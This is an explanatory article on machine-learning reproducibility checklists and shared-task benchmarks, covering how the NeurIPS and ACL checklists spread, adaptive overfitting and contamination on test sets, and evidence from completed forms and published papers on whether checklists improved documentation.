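# Reproducibility checklists and shared-task benchmarks in machine learning: what they achieve and their criticisms

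## What reproducibility checklists and shared tasks are

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most published claims in the field are empirical. A team trains a program (a model), measures how often it is right, and reports that it beats earlier ones. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, and classed 92% of them as empirical. Readers usually cannot check the numbers in such papers from the text alone.

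Machine learning researchers use two tools to help keep reported results trustworthy. A reproducibility checklist is a form on which authors state whether their paper reports items such as code, data splits and error bars. A shared task is a problem on which many groups compete using the same data, the same metric (the rule for computing a score) and the same test set. The organisers keep the test set out of training and use it to estimate how well a system does on new cases.

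Some critics doubt that filling in a checklist changes what researchers do. Others suspect that years of competition on a shared task's fixed test set produce scores that do not hold on new data.

### Why a result can fail to reproduce

Suppose a team wants a program that names the species of a bird in a photograph. The team collects labelled photographs and splits them into three sets: one for training, one (the validation set) for choosing between versions of the program, and one for the final test. It picks hyperparameters, which are settings that the training procedure does not learn, such as the size of the model. Training starts from random numbers determined by a number called the seed. The team then reports an accuracy of 84%. A second team trying to reproduce that result from the paper can go wrong at any of these steps.

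Missing code is the most obvious obstacle to reproducing a result, because a few pages of prose leave out hundreds of small decisions. Joelle Pineau, the computer scientist behind the best-known checklist, watched students at McGill University try to improve another laboratory's model and fail to get it working at all. In Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*, Pineau recalls that the students had to read a lot of papers and code, and correspond with the authors, before they learned that some "creative manipulations" were necessary to approach the published results. Coakley and colleagues point out that even released code can fail to give the published result because of errors, broken software dependencies or updates made after publication.

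If the first team tried two hundred hyperparameter settings and reported only the best one, the second team has to guess or repeat the search. An unreported search can also make the paper's main comparison unfair, because a team that tunes its own method for weeks and runs the rival method on default settings will tend to find its own method better. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which newly proposed methods often turned out no better than older ones after a more thorough hyperparameter search.

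Running the same code with a different random seed produces a somewhat different model and a different score, and some reported improvements vanish when the seed changes. Hardware and software versions add further variation. This variation would matter little if papers claimed large improvements, but it can reverse the ranking of two methods that differ by half a percentage point.

Undocumented data splits are a less noticeable problem. If the paper does not record which photographs were in the test set, the second team will test on different ones. Worse, the first team may have split the data carelessly. Ten shots of the same sparrow, taken in one burst, can end up divided between the training and test sets. The model is then tested on near-copies of its training photographs, which researchers call leakage.

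Pineau and colleagues give a longer list that includes faults of a different kind: wrong statistical tests, selective reporting, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Better documentation would help the second team reach 84% again, but it would not make an overstated conclusion true.

### What "reproducible" means

Researchers use the word "reproducibility" in at least two ways. Pineau and colleagues classify repeat studies by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. They call a result reproducible if the same analysis of the same data produces it again, and replicable if the same analysis produces it again with different data. A result is robust if it holds under a different analysis of the same data, such as a rewrite of the code, and generalisable if it holds when both change.

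Coakley and colleagues do not distinguish between reproducibility and replication. They call a result reproducible when independent investigators can draw the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original team shared. Odd Erik Gundersen, one of those colleagues and a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), divides reproducibility in this broad sense into degrees, based on whether the original team shares only a description, a description with code, a description with data, or all three.

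The choice of definition affects what counts as success. If the second team writes its own bird classifier from the paper's description, runs it on the original photographs and gets 84%, the result shows robustness under the narrow definition and reproducibility under the broad one. Running the first team's program on the first team's data is the easiest test to pass and in one respect the weakest, since any bug in the program will produce the same wrong number again. The broad definition is more useful for comparing studies. It means that independent investigators reach a paper's results by following its documentation, using its code and data where these are available. Code, data and trained models that authors release with a paper are collectively called artifacts.

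### The checklist and how it spread

Machine learning borrowed checklists from other fields. Pineau and colleagues mention the pre-flight checklists that Boeing began using in 1935 after a prototype crashed, and the World Health Organization's surgical checklists, but they modelled their own checklist directly on a reporting form that the journal *Nature* uses for the life sciences. Gundersen, Gil and Aha (2018), in *On Reproducible AI*, had already drawn up a checklist for authors and encouraged reviewers for AAAI, a large general AI conference, to use it.

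The checklist that spread furthest started at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the largest in the field, where Pineau proposed it in late 2018. The organisers first tried it on accepted NeurIPS 2018 papers, and authors filled it in when they submitted their final versions, due in January 2019. The feedback led to small edits, mostly for clarity. The organisers made the checklist compulsory for NeurIPS 2019, and authors had to complete it at submission in May and again with the final version in October. They answered each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment.

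That 2019 version has seventeen items in three groups, for models and algorithms, for theoretical claims, and for figures and tables that present empirical results. Several match the failures of the bird example almost one for one:

- How the authors divided their data between training, validation and testing
- "The range of hyper-parameters considered", together with the method for choosing among them
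- "The exact number of evaluation runs"
- "Clearly defined error bars"

NeurIPS introduced the form in 2019, along with a code-release policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, which NeurIPS did not enforce, authors were expected to release code for accepted papers that presented new algorithms. A year later the conference added a separate list for judging whether released code is complete, which Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) describes. Any improvement in papers after 2019 could therefore have several causes.

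In 2021 the NeurIPS program chairs added the reproducibility items to a wider "paper checklist" that also covers limitations, ethics and harm to society. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs also moved the form from the submission website into the paper template, hoping that authors would look at it while still doing the work. This was sensible, because authors who first see a question about the number of runs an hour before the deadline can do little about it.

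The current form has sixteen items, five of which deal directly with experiments. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete it but does not count it towards the nine-page limit. According to the template for 2026 papers, NeurIPS will "desk reject" any paper without the checklist, which means turning it down before any reviewer reads it. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to each item and add a sentence or two of justification, although the separate NeurIPS guidelines page still describes the justification as optional. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with accepted papers.

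A "No" on the NeurIPS checklist is generally not grounds for rejection. The conference calls it "perfectly acceptable" with a proper reason, for example that computing error bars would have required too much computation. Reviewers cannot reject a paper solely because its code is not released, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. But for a paper with experiments, a "No" on whether it discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". The conference therefore requires an answer to every question but presses authors to follow the practice itself on only a few. Penalizing a "No" more heavily would give authors more reason to change their habits, but also more reason to tick "Yes" when it isn't true.

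Other conferences followed with forms of varying strictness. Coakley and colleagues dated each form and compared them on seven items: pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in semi-formal language), open code, open datasets, data splits, hardware, software versions and experimental setup.

| Conference | Introduced | Items of the seven that the form leaves out | What authors must do |
|---|---|---|---|
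| NeurIPS | 2019 | Pseudocode | Complete it or face desk rejection (2026) |
| AAAI | 2021 | Data splits | Complete it and attach it to the paper (2026 conference) |
| IJCAI | 2021 | None | Nothing; authors may use it to check their own work (2026) |
| ICLR | 2022 | All except open code and open datasets | Nothing; the statement is optional |
| ICML | 2023 | Pseudocode, software versions | Check the paper against guidelines (2024) |

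The dates in the table are somewhat uncertain. Pineau and colleagues report that ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, adapted their checklist for its 2020 meeting, three years before the date in the table. ICML's later guidelines derive from the NeurIPS paper checklist, and ICML tells reviewers to take those guidelines into account.

The checklists differ in how they are used as well as in what they cover. AAAI lets authors answer "partial" to many questions, which probably describes most papers more accurately than yes or no. The first checklist from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2020) put questions about reasoning, such as whether the paper "clearly states what claims are being investigated", before those about code. By 2026, IJCAI no longer expected authors to submit the checklist and instead had reviewers grade reproducibility.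 A paper with a new algorithm cannot be graded "convincing" or "credible" unless it includes an outline or pseudocode.

Natural language processing (NLP) researchers developed their own checklist, based on work by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. The field's main conferences, including ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, are known together as the *ACL conferences, and they required the checklist from 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) lists nineteen items. The checklist covers tuning in more detail than the NeurIPS one, with separate items for the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of search trials and the "validation performance for each reported test result". At most of these conferences, authors had to answer every item, but they did not have to include the information in the paper, and nobody outside the review process saw their answers.

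ACL Rolling Review, which now handles submissions for these conferences, uses a broader form that it says draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two earlier language-processing lists. According to its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, the answers are published with each accepted paper from that conference onwards, and misleading answers can lead to desk rejection. Publication lets any reader compare the answers with the paper.

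Until someone compares a completed checklist with the paper, it is only the authors' own report. The share of authors who tick "yes" for an item can differ from the documentation rate, which is the share of papers in which a reader finds that item.

### The parts of a shared task

A shared task relies much less on testimony. To turn the bird problem into one, the organisers gather 20,000 labelled photographs and draw 1,000 at random for the test set. They publish the other 19,000 with their labels as training data. They also publish the test photographs, but keep the labels on a scoring server that only they control. They announce in advance that the metric is accuracy, the share of photographs for which a system names the right species.

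A team entering the task sets aside 2,000 of the training photographs for validation, trains several dozen versions of its system on the remaining 17,000, and keeps the one that does best on the 2,000. It then runs that version once on the test photographs and uploads a file of 1,000 lines, each with a photograph's number and a species name. The server compares the file with the hidden labels, finds 842 matches, and posts 84.2% on the leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. This puts the team in sixth place, but the team isn't told which 158 birds it got wrong.

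Organisers use various rules to limit how much competitors can learn about the test set. Some have teams upload the program itself, so that even the test photographs stay hidden. Many limit the number of submissions per day. Some show scores on only one part of the test set during the contest and use the other part for the final ranking.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, with or without an organised competition. Benchmarks far outnumber shared tasks. Many have public test labels, so researchers can score their own systems, which is convenient but removes the protection that hidden labels provide.

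Even a perfectly run competition can measure the wrong thing. If every duck in the dataset is sitting on water, a model can score well by learning to recognise water. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure, and keeping the labels secret does not improve it.

### Why a test set is honest once

The case for a hidden test set is statistical. Let the model's true accuracy, over all photographs of the relevant kind, be $p$. If the organisers drew $n$ test photographs at random from that kind, and the team finished the model without any knowledge of them, then the model gets each one right with probability $p$. The score is therefore equal to $p$ on average, and it typically misses by about

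$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.84$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is roughly 1.2 percentage points. A score of 84.2% may be a little high or low, but it is not biased in either direction.

The argument holds only if the model is built before its score is known. Once the team uses a score to decide what to upload next, the next model is no longer independent of the test photographs. Suppose the team uploads 100 versions that all have a true accuracy of 84% and differ only in which birds they happen to get wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the luckiest will score around 87%, which is above its true accuracy by about two and a half times the typical error. The team will naturally keep that version and build on it, so the leaderboard score will be three points too high even though nobody has cheated. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions of one model tend to get the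 same pictures wrong.

Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of test scores that occurs when researchers choose later models based on earlier scores on the same test set. Pineau and colleagues list neglect of it among the reasons why results fail to hold up. One team can cause it by submitting repeatedly, but so can a hundred teams that submit once each, if every team starts from the method at the top of the leaderboard.

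Two other problems produce the same symptom, and people often confuse the three. Suppose a model scores 87% on the leaderboard but only 84% on 1,000 new photographs that the organisers collect. Adaptive overfitting, described above, could explain the gap. So could contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. For example, the team may have added training pictures from a photo-sharing site that included 190 of the test photographs, with the species in the caption. If the model memorised those 190 and gets 84% of the other 810 right, it scores 87%. Contamination can inflate a score on a single submission, and the team may not know it happened.

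Alternatively, the original score may have been accurate. If the original photographs were taken in summer and the new ones in winter, when the light is poor and some species have duller plumage, a model can be right on 87% of the summer photographs and 84% of the winter ones. This is distribution shift, a difference between two sets of data that changes scores even without overfitting. The model would be less accurate on winter photographs, but that is not evidence that the competition overstated its accuracy on summer ones.

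In principle, overfitting, contamination and distribution shift are easy to separate. On new summer photographs, which no model has trained on, the score would fall to 84% if the cause were overfitting or contamination and stay at 87% if it were the season. Deleting the 190 copies from the old test set would remove the inflation due to contamination but do little about overfitting. In practice, nobody can repeat an old data collection exactly, because the sources and the people who write the labels have changed. A new test set therefore nearly always brings some distribution shift, and a drop in scores needs interpretation before it counts as evidence against the old test set.

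### Two different jobs

On a checklist, authors describe what they did, and someone else may or may not verify it. In a shared task, someone other than the author does the scoring, whatever the author discloses. The organisers also set the same test set and metric for every competitor in advance, whereas authors only report such choices on a checklist. Each team tunes its own entry, so nobody wins by running a rival's method carelessly.

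But a shared task leaves the rest of the experiment undocumented. The bird team could top the leaderboard without describing its system, reporting its search, or disclosing that it tried forty seeds. The score would be correct for that system, but a second team still couldn't build it. A checklist covers this documentation but doesn't verify the result. An author can answer all sixteen questions truthfully, release all the code, and still have a wrong result, because the form records whether the paper gives the number of runs, not whether three runs were enough.

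## Evidence from completed checklists

A conference that makes authors complete a checklist ends up holding thousands of forms. These are the cheapest evidence on how checklists work, because nobody has to read the papers. Researchers have analyzed four large sets:

| Conference | Papers | Which papers | Who could see the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | All submissions | Reviewers |
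| EMNLP 2020, NAACL 2021, ACL 2021, EMNLP 2021 | 10,405 | Submissions, without those that authors withdrew or the chairs desk-rejected | Reviewers |
| ACL 2023 | 1,975 | Accepted papers | Everyone |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,214 | Accepted papers | Everyone |

Pineau and colleagues studied the NeurIPS forms, and Magnusson and colleagues studied the 10,405 forms from natural language processing. In *ConfReady*, Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2025) collected the ACL 2023 forms to test software that helps authors complete checklists. In August 2026, two researchers published an analysis of the EMNLP 2025 forms.

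### What authors answered

On the NeurIPS 2019 checklist, authors ticked "yes" for a clear description of the mathematical setting, algorithm or model in 97% of submissions, and for a description of how they ran their experiments in 89%. The 89% figure is plausible, since authors listed theory as the main subject of 9% of submissions, and these may have had no experiments to describe.

Authors said they clearly defined the measure or statistic they reported in 87% of submissions, yet they marked error bars as not applicable in 36%. Theory papers can't account for all of that 36%. Since 89% of submissions were said to describe experiments, at least 25% must have combined experiments with a "not applicable" answer on error bars. Perhaps many of these authors had done a single expensive training run, but then the accurate answer was "no".

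Authors have a motive to exaggerate what their paper includes and little reason to deny including something, so the omissions they report give a fairly safe minimum for how much is missing. In the language-processing data, 62.7% of all answers were "Yes", but only 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to code. Of the submissions without code, 21.2% also reported none of the efficiency measures, such as running time, which are hard to work out without the code.

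The answers on new data are worse. Authors collected new data for about 44.5% of submissions, and in 14.1% of those, roughly 650 papers, they said they did not describe how they collected it. Nearly one in eleven of the new-data submissions neither described the collection nor shared the data, which left reviewers very little to assess, but the conferences still accepted 28.9% of these.

Even these minimums are slightly uncertain. The authors' comments show that some ticked "No" when an item didn't apply to their work. Among authors who planned to release their code later, some answered "Yes", others "No" or "N/A".

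### How far to trust a "Yes"

In these studies, only code submission at NeurIPS 2019 had a large independent check, because reviewers also recorded whether each submission came with code. Authors said they had included code with about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer agreed for 71.5% of those. Magnusson and colleagues express the same result as a drop from 38.8% to 27.7% of all submissions, and treat the difference as false reporting. If authors in natural language processing overreported at the same rate, the share of their submissions with code would be about 33%, not the 45.9% they reported.

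Some claims to have provided code may have been wrongly judged false, because a reviewer who never opened the supplementary file could miss code that was there. But the check was also lenient, since it required only one reviewer to confirm that code existed, and that reviewer didn't have to run it. Of the 5,298 reviews that reported code, 2,255 came from reviewers who had looked at it, and 1,315 called it useful. How much authors overclaim on the other checklist items is unknown. A reviewer can see a link to code at a glance, but has to search the whole text and its appendices to find out whether the paper gives the bounds of every hyperparameter.

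Checklist answers depend on the wording of the items as well as on authors' honesty. EMNLP 2020 asked authors for a rather technical statistic: the expected validation performance after a given number of hyperparameter trials, or a similar mean and variance. EMNLP 2021 asked for any summary statistics of the results, such as a mean or error bars. The share of "Yes" answers changed by 27.3 percentage points between the two conferences, far more than for any item whose wording stayed the same.

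An author can also tick "Yes" in good faith for an item that the paper only partly covers. One question on the ACL 2023 form asks for the number of parameters, the total computing budget and the computing infrastructure. When Galarnyk and colleagues had language models answer it from the papers' text, the models often answered "No" unless they found all three. The papers' authors had typically ticked "Yes" and cited a section without saying which of the three it contained.

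Some authors probably didn't read the questions. To detect this, the organizers of the language-processing conferences included one item, on describing the model, to which almost everyone should answer "Yes", and 96.3% did. This item catches people who answer "No" or "N/A" to every question but not those who always answer "Yes". Magnusson and colleagues found 664 forms with "Yes" for every answer, about 6% of the total. The papers submitted with these forms had acceptance rates between 3.3 and 9.9 percentage points below average, depending on the conference.

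Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors were bypassing the form. They see the low acceptance rate as a good sign because it suggests that reviewers judged the paper and ignored the checklist answers. Both points are reasonable, but new data may also explain part of the gap. An author who ticks "Yes" to everything has also claimed to describe newly collected data, and submissions with new data are accepted less often in general. Their acceptance rate was 5.1 percentage points below that of other submissions and nearly 3 points below the overall average. A difference of that size could account for most of the gap at NAACL 2021, where it was smallest, but not at EMNLP 2020, where it was largest.

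### The rise in code release

According to the NeurIPS forms, about 40% of submissions linked to code in May 2019, and 74.4% of final versions did in October. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers all 6,743 submissions and the second covers only the 21.1% that NeurIPS accepted.

At ICML 2019, which had a code policy but not yet a checklist, 36% of submissions had code at the start and 67% of accepted papers had it at the end. Magnusson and colleagues cite a separate report on ICML in which 43% of the papers that were eventually accepted already had code at submission. The share of accepted papers with code therefore still rose substantially, from 43% to 67%, or to 64% by that report's count. About 7 of the 31 points between 36% and 67% came from selection, because papers with code made up a larger share of accepted papers than of all submissions.

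The comparison with the previous year is fairer, because both figures describe accepted papers. Fewer than half of the final NeurIPS 2018 papers had code, compared with 74.4% in 2019. The checklist is an unlikely cause of this increase, because ICML reached 67% in the same year without one.

NeurIPS and ICML put slightly different pressure on authors to share code. The NeurIPS policy was voluntary and applied only after acceptance, while ICML asked for code from the start and said that its availability would count in decisions. ICML told authors that reviewers would treat code as extra evidence for their results and that papers with code would receive more visibility, but that a credible paper could be accepted without it. Authors shared slightly more code under the softer NeurIPS policy, but two conferences are too few to show which kind of pressure works better.

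Before the policy took effect, people objected that companies could not release proprietary software or confidential data. According to Pineau and colleagues, authors from industry tended to hold back their code at submission, but most reported providing it by the final deadline. Their papers also had a higher acceptance rate than those from universities.

### Acceptance and "Yes" answers

Papers with more "Yes" answers are more likely to be accepted. Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "Yes" answers and fitted a line to the groups' acceptance rates. Across the four conferences, the line accounts for 53% of the variation in acceptance rate between groups ($r^2 = 0.53$).

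That number describes group averages, which remove almost all the variation between individual papers, so it does not mean that the form predicts half of what determines whether a paper is accepted. The differences for single answers are small. The overall acceptance rate was 39.4%, counting both the main conference and Findings, a second tier of publication. The rate was 0.9 points higher for a "Yes" and 0.7 points lower for a "No".

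The data can't show whether the checklist caused even this small difference, because every author in the study had to fill it in, so there is no group of papers without a checklist to compare with. The answers do vary, but they depend on what kind of team wrote the paper and what kind of paper it is.

Suppose that half of all teams are careful and half are in a hurry. The careful teams tick "Yes" 80% of the time and get 42% of their papers accepted. The hurried teams tick "Yes" 50% of the time and get 37% accepted. Suppose also that within each group, a paper's chances don't depend on its checklist answers. The acceptance rate is still 40.1% for "Yes" answers and 38.4% for the rest, because more of the "Yes" answers come from careful teams. This gap is about the size of the real one, even though the checklist has no effect in this example.

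The type of paper can also affect how checklist answers relate to acceptance. Papers whose authors ticked "Yes" for describing how they collected new data had a below-average acceptance rate, but the description itself is unlikely to have caused this. Papers with new data may be harder to reproduce, and Magnusson and colleagues also suspect that reviewers in the field undervalue such work.

At NeurIPS 2019, some "yes" answers were associated with lower acceptance. Pineau and colleagues found that "yes" went with higher acceptance on many items, but that papers marked "not applicable" did better on several questions about figures and tables. They could not explain this, and the effect disappeared when they looked only at papers whose reviewers had found the checklist useful. Magnusson and colleagues, reading the same data, found that papers marked "yes" had below-average acceptance rates on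 all but one of the items about empirical results. If "yes" answers improved papers, it would be odd for them to go with higher acceptance in one field and lower acceptance in a neighboring one.

The results for code are also inconsistent. The ICML figures above imply that about 27% of submissions with code were accepted, compared with 20% of those without. NeurIPS reviewers likewise gave higher scores to papers with code. In language processing, reviewers rated papers with code as more reproducible by 0.30 on a five-point scale, the largest difference for any item, yet those papers were hardly more likely to be accepted. These reviewers seem to have noticed the code but given it little weight.

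Acceptance is a poor measure of quality. Pineau and colleagues describe a NeurIPS 2014 experiment in which two separate groups of reviewers judged the same tenth of the submissions. The groups disagreed on 57% of the accepted papers. Acceptance decisions could therefore easily fail to reflect an improvement in the quality of papers.

### Did reporting improve?

Magnusson and colleagues examined whether authors report more than they did before the checklist. For a baseline, they used data from Jesse Dodge, a co-author, who had earlier worked with other colleagues to read 50 randomly chosen EMNLP 2018 papers and note which of ten items each one reported. They compared these rates with the "Yes" rates on the checklists of papers accepted in 2020 and 2021. The later rates were higher for eight of the ten items, including items on efficiency, validation performance and hyperparameters.

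The two sides of the comparison measure different things. In 2018 a reader had to find the item in the paper, whereas later the author only had to say it was there. Suppose that 40% of papers reported some item in both periods, and that 71.5% of "Yes" answers were correct, as with code at NeurIPS. The later rate would then appear as 56%, a rise of 16 points even though reporting had not changed. The 2018 sample is also small. For an item that half of papers report, a sample of 50 typically misses the true rate by about 7 points, and can easily miss it by twice that.

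Another bias works in the opposite direction, because the 2018 sample included only papers with experimental results, whereas the later data cover all papers, including some to which the items don't apply. Magnusson and colleagues point out both problems and call the improvement "possible", which seems right. It would be better to assess papers from before and after the checklist in the same way, as Coakley and colleagues did by machine for their 56,800 papers.

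The answers changed little after the checklist was introduced. No item differed by more than 6.6 points between any two of the four conferences, and the average largest difference was 2.2 points, leaving aside items whose wording had changed and the effects of a new option to leave questions blank. Magnusson and colleagues conclude that reporting improved at first and then stagnated. But the figures would also jump once and then stay flat if the initial rise came from having authors describe their own papers instead of having readers count what was reported, rather than from better reporting. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the completed checklists, and four conferences in about a year cover too short a period to show much about a trend.

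### What reviewers thought

Reviewers were lukewarm about the usefulness of checklist answers. At NeurIPS 2019, 34% said that the answers were useful for evaluating the submission. At NAACL and ACL 2021, 17.0% called them "very useful", 59.9% "somewhat useful" and 23.2% "not useful". These results are not directly comparable, because NeurIPS reviewers had no "somewhat" option and could say that they hadn't read the form.

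Pineau and colleagues also found that reviewers who thought the checklist useful gave higher scores, and took this as a sign that it helps. It could equally mean that reviewers who like a paper also view its checklist more favourably. Comments from language-processing authors whose reviewers had found the checklist useless are more convincing. Some had trained no models, or had taken their hyperparameters from earlier work, so few of the checklist's questions about training a model applied to their papers. Authors answered "N/A" to every hyperparameter question in 22% of all submissions, and the checklist fitted research on the psychology of language especially badly.

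Pineau and colleagues wrote that "we do not have concluding evidence" that the checklist, the code policy or the reproduction challenge improved the quality of submitted or published work. They left open whether authors answered the checklist accurately and whether completing it benefited them. The encouraging signs they reported were mostly of authors' willingness to participate. Submissions rose by nearly 40% that year, so the new demands had evidently not driven many authors away.

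### The box-ticking criticism

The harshest critics think a form that relies on the author's word is nearly worthless as a check. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a position paper, argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because an author who invented the results can tick "yes" on every item. The checklist may not verify even intention, since authors may tick boxes on deadline day without much thought. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that "yes" was the most common answer at NeurIPS 2024.

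The criticism is correct about fraud, but catching fraud was never the main purpose of checklists. A checklist that nobody verifies can still work as a reminder if authors take it seriously. The 2026 analysis of the EMNLP forms examined whether they do.

Its two authors used software to extract 73,922 answers from the forms of 1,809 main-conference papers and 1,405 Findings papers. They checked the output against the original files for 71 papers and found three errors in 2,911 items, so the extraction is reliable. They concluded that authors treat the checklist largely as a formality and that it does not promote responsible research. Their evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from the main conference.

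Authors who answer "No" are supposed to explain why. The researchers judged the explanation inadequate in 934 of 2,074 cases, about 45%, which is their best-known number. They counted any explanation of more than ten words as adequate, and "brief" ones (up to ten words) and empty ones as inadequate. But ten words are often enough, and the researchers acknowledge that an answer of that length can be perfectly good. In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review gives "We were unable to find the license for the dataset we used" as an example of a proper justification. This has twelve words and would pass, but without "we used" it would mean practically the same thing and fail.

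Of the 934 failures, 721 were brief and 213 were empty. Counting only the empty ones, which are indisputably failures, lowers the share of clearly inadequate explanations from 45% to about 10%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Some short answers are surely useless, but so are some long ones, which a word count would not detect.

Contradictory answers are stronger evidence of carelessness. The form has general questions, such as whether the authors used or created scientific artifacts, followed by detailed ones that make sense only after a "Yes". In 281 of the 1,809 main-conference forms (15.5%), the authors answered "No" to a general question and then "Yes" to a detailed one beneath it. For Findings papers the rate was 18.1%. The summary of the analysis gives a rate of 6% for all checklists, but combining the two groups gives about 17%, so the 6% must come from a different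 way of counting or be a mistake.

Contradictions show that an author was inattentive or confused by the form, but the paper may still contain the information. More than half of the affected forms had contradictions in the section on artifacts. An author who used a public dataset but released nothing might well answer "No" to the general question there and then cite the dataset's creators in response to a detailed one. The researchers recommend disabling the detailed questions after a "No", which would prevent the contradictions without any change to the research.

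The researchers also report that 53% of authors dismissed the risks or social impacts of their work. The question on the form is only whether the paper discusses any potential risks, and ACL Rolling Review tells authors that it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application. The researchers counted 223 "No" explanations for this question, equal to about 12% of the main-conference forms, so most of the 53% seem to have answered "N/A". On published forms, such as the *Responsible NLP Checklist* of Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), "N/A" means that the authors think the question does not apply to their work, though some of them are no doubt wrong. The figure has little to do with reproducibility, and the researchers found that authors answered "Yes" far more often to the questions about artifacts and experiments.

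A last complaint is that authors repeatedly cite the same few sections of their paper. In the median form, authors cited each section for 2.25 questions, and the researchers describe the exercise as lazy. But the official guidance allows several answers to point to one section, and a well-organized paper may describe its whole experimental setup in one place.

The EMNLP forms show that a sizeable minority of authors fill them in carelessly. They don't show that most do, let alone that the careless forms belong to badly documented papers. Careless forms and poor documentation may be connected, though, since Galarnyk and colleagues mention that the ACL 2023 program chairs thought sloppy checklists went along with sloppy work elsewhere in the paper and with lower acceptance.

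Conferences try to discourage box-ticking by publishing authors' checklist answers. ACL Rolling Review expects authors to be "extra careful and thorough" once their answers appear beside the paper. ACL 2023 tried this two years earlier, and the evidence from it is mixed. About 1% of its papers (23 of 1,975) had all-"Yes" forms, compared with 6% in 2020 and 2021. The drop may have other causes, because the 2023 figure covers only accepted papers and the newer form includes questions about human annotators that many authors can't truthfully answer "Yes". Even though the forms were made public, 114 papers appeared with a blank form and another 34 with none.

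A published checklist at least points readers to the relevant sections of a paper. The 2026 analysis matched about 91% of the section references to the text of the papers, so a reader could check a sample of "Yes" answers to see whether the cited sections contain what the authors claimed. The analysis left that comparison for later work.

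## Evidence from papers published before and after checklists

Researchers can avoid relying on unreliable "Yes" answers in checklists by examining the papers themselves. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to do this for their 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI. Documentation improved a great deal between 2014 and 2024. They found no evidence that checklists sped up the improvement, although their own figures for NeurIPS fit that conclusion rather poorly.

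### How a language model coded the papers

The team gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap Google model, the plain text of one paper at a time and asked it about the seven items on which they had compared the conferences' forms, from pseudocode to experimental setup. For each item, the model had to answer yes or no and quote the passage supporting its answer. It also separated theoretical papers from empirical ones, which left 52,328 papers to analyze.

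The criteria were lenient. A paper counted as having open code if it linked to any code, even if the link no longer worked or the code was incomplete. It counted as having "open datasets" if it used any well-known public dataset, even if its authors had released nothing.

The team refined the model's instructions using 400 papers that Gundersen and another researcher had coded by hand for an earlier study. They dropped items that the model couldn't code reliably, and items that almost all or almost no papers reported, such as an explicit hypothesis. They then hand-coded 160 papers drawn at random from the full set. The model's coding matched the human coding for 97.5% of these papers on hardware and 93% on open code, but only 80% on experimental setup.

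Most of the model's mistakes were counting information as documented when the human readers had not. The published error rates imply that the human readers found an adequate description of the setup in 101 of the 160 papers, while the model found one in 131. For software versions, the counts were 14 and 18. The documentation rates for these two items are therefore too high. Their trends could still be right if the model overcounted equally in every year, but 160 papers are too few to check that.

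### More code and more open data

The share of empirical papers that linked to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share that used open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Papers that documented at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% documented all seven in 2024. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they calculated this from the same documentation rates and the results of a small earlier study, so it is not separate evidence of improvement.

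Progress has been uneven across computer science. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) examined 168 papers published between 2016 and 2025 in one track of GECCO, a conference on algorithms inspired by natural selection. Only 36.9% of them came with any material beyond the manuscript.

The share of papers with code at the five large conferences began rising before any of them had a checklist. Between 2014 and 2018, it rose by about 4.2 percentage points a year. Anyone who compared one year before the checklists with one year after would credit the checklists with growth that was already under way.

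### Comparing the trends

Coakley and colleagues allowed for the existing growth by fitting one straight line to the yearly documentation rates before each checklist and another to the rates after it. They did this for seven items at five conferences, which gave 35 pairs of lines. If a checklist made documentation rates rise faster, the second line should be steeper than the first.

The second line was steeper in 15 of the 35 pairs. Chance alone would give 17 or 18 on average, and statistical significance would have required about 23. Coakley and colleagues concluded that checklists "did not systematically improve the documentation rates". They suggest that a broader movement towards open science produced both the better papers and the checklists. They note one exception, hardware, where the trend steepened at all five conferences.

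NeurIPS has the longest record after a checklist, with six years of papers. Its trends, in percentage points a year, were:

| Item | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 | On the 2019 form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | 0.59 | No |
| Open code | 5.04 | 4.91 | Yes |
| Open datasets | 2.77 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Data splits | 0.28 | 2.10 | Yes |
| Hardware | 0.81 | 11.74 | Yes |
| Software versions | 0.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
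| Experimental setup | −0.80 | 3.06 | Yes |

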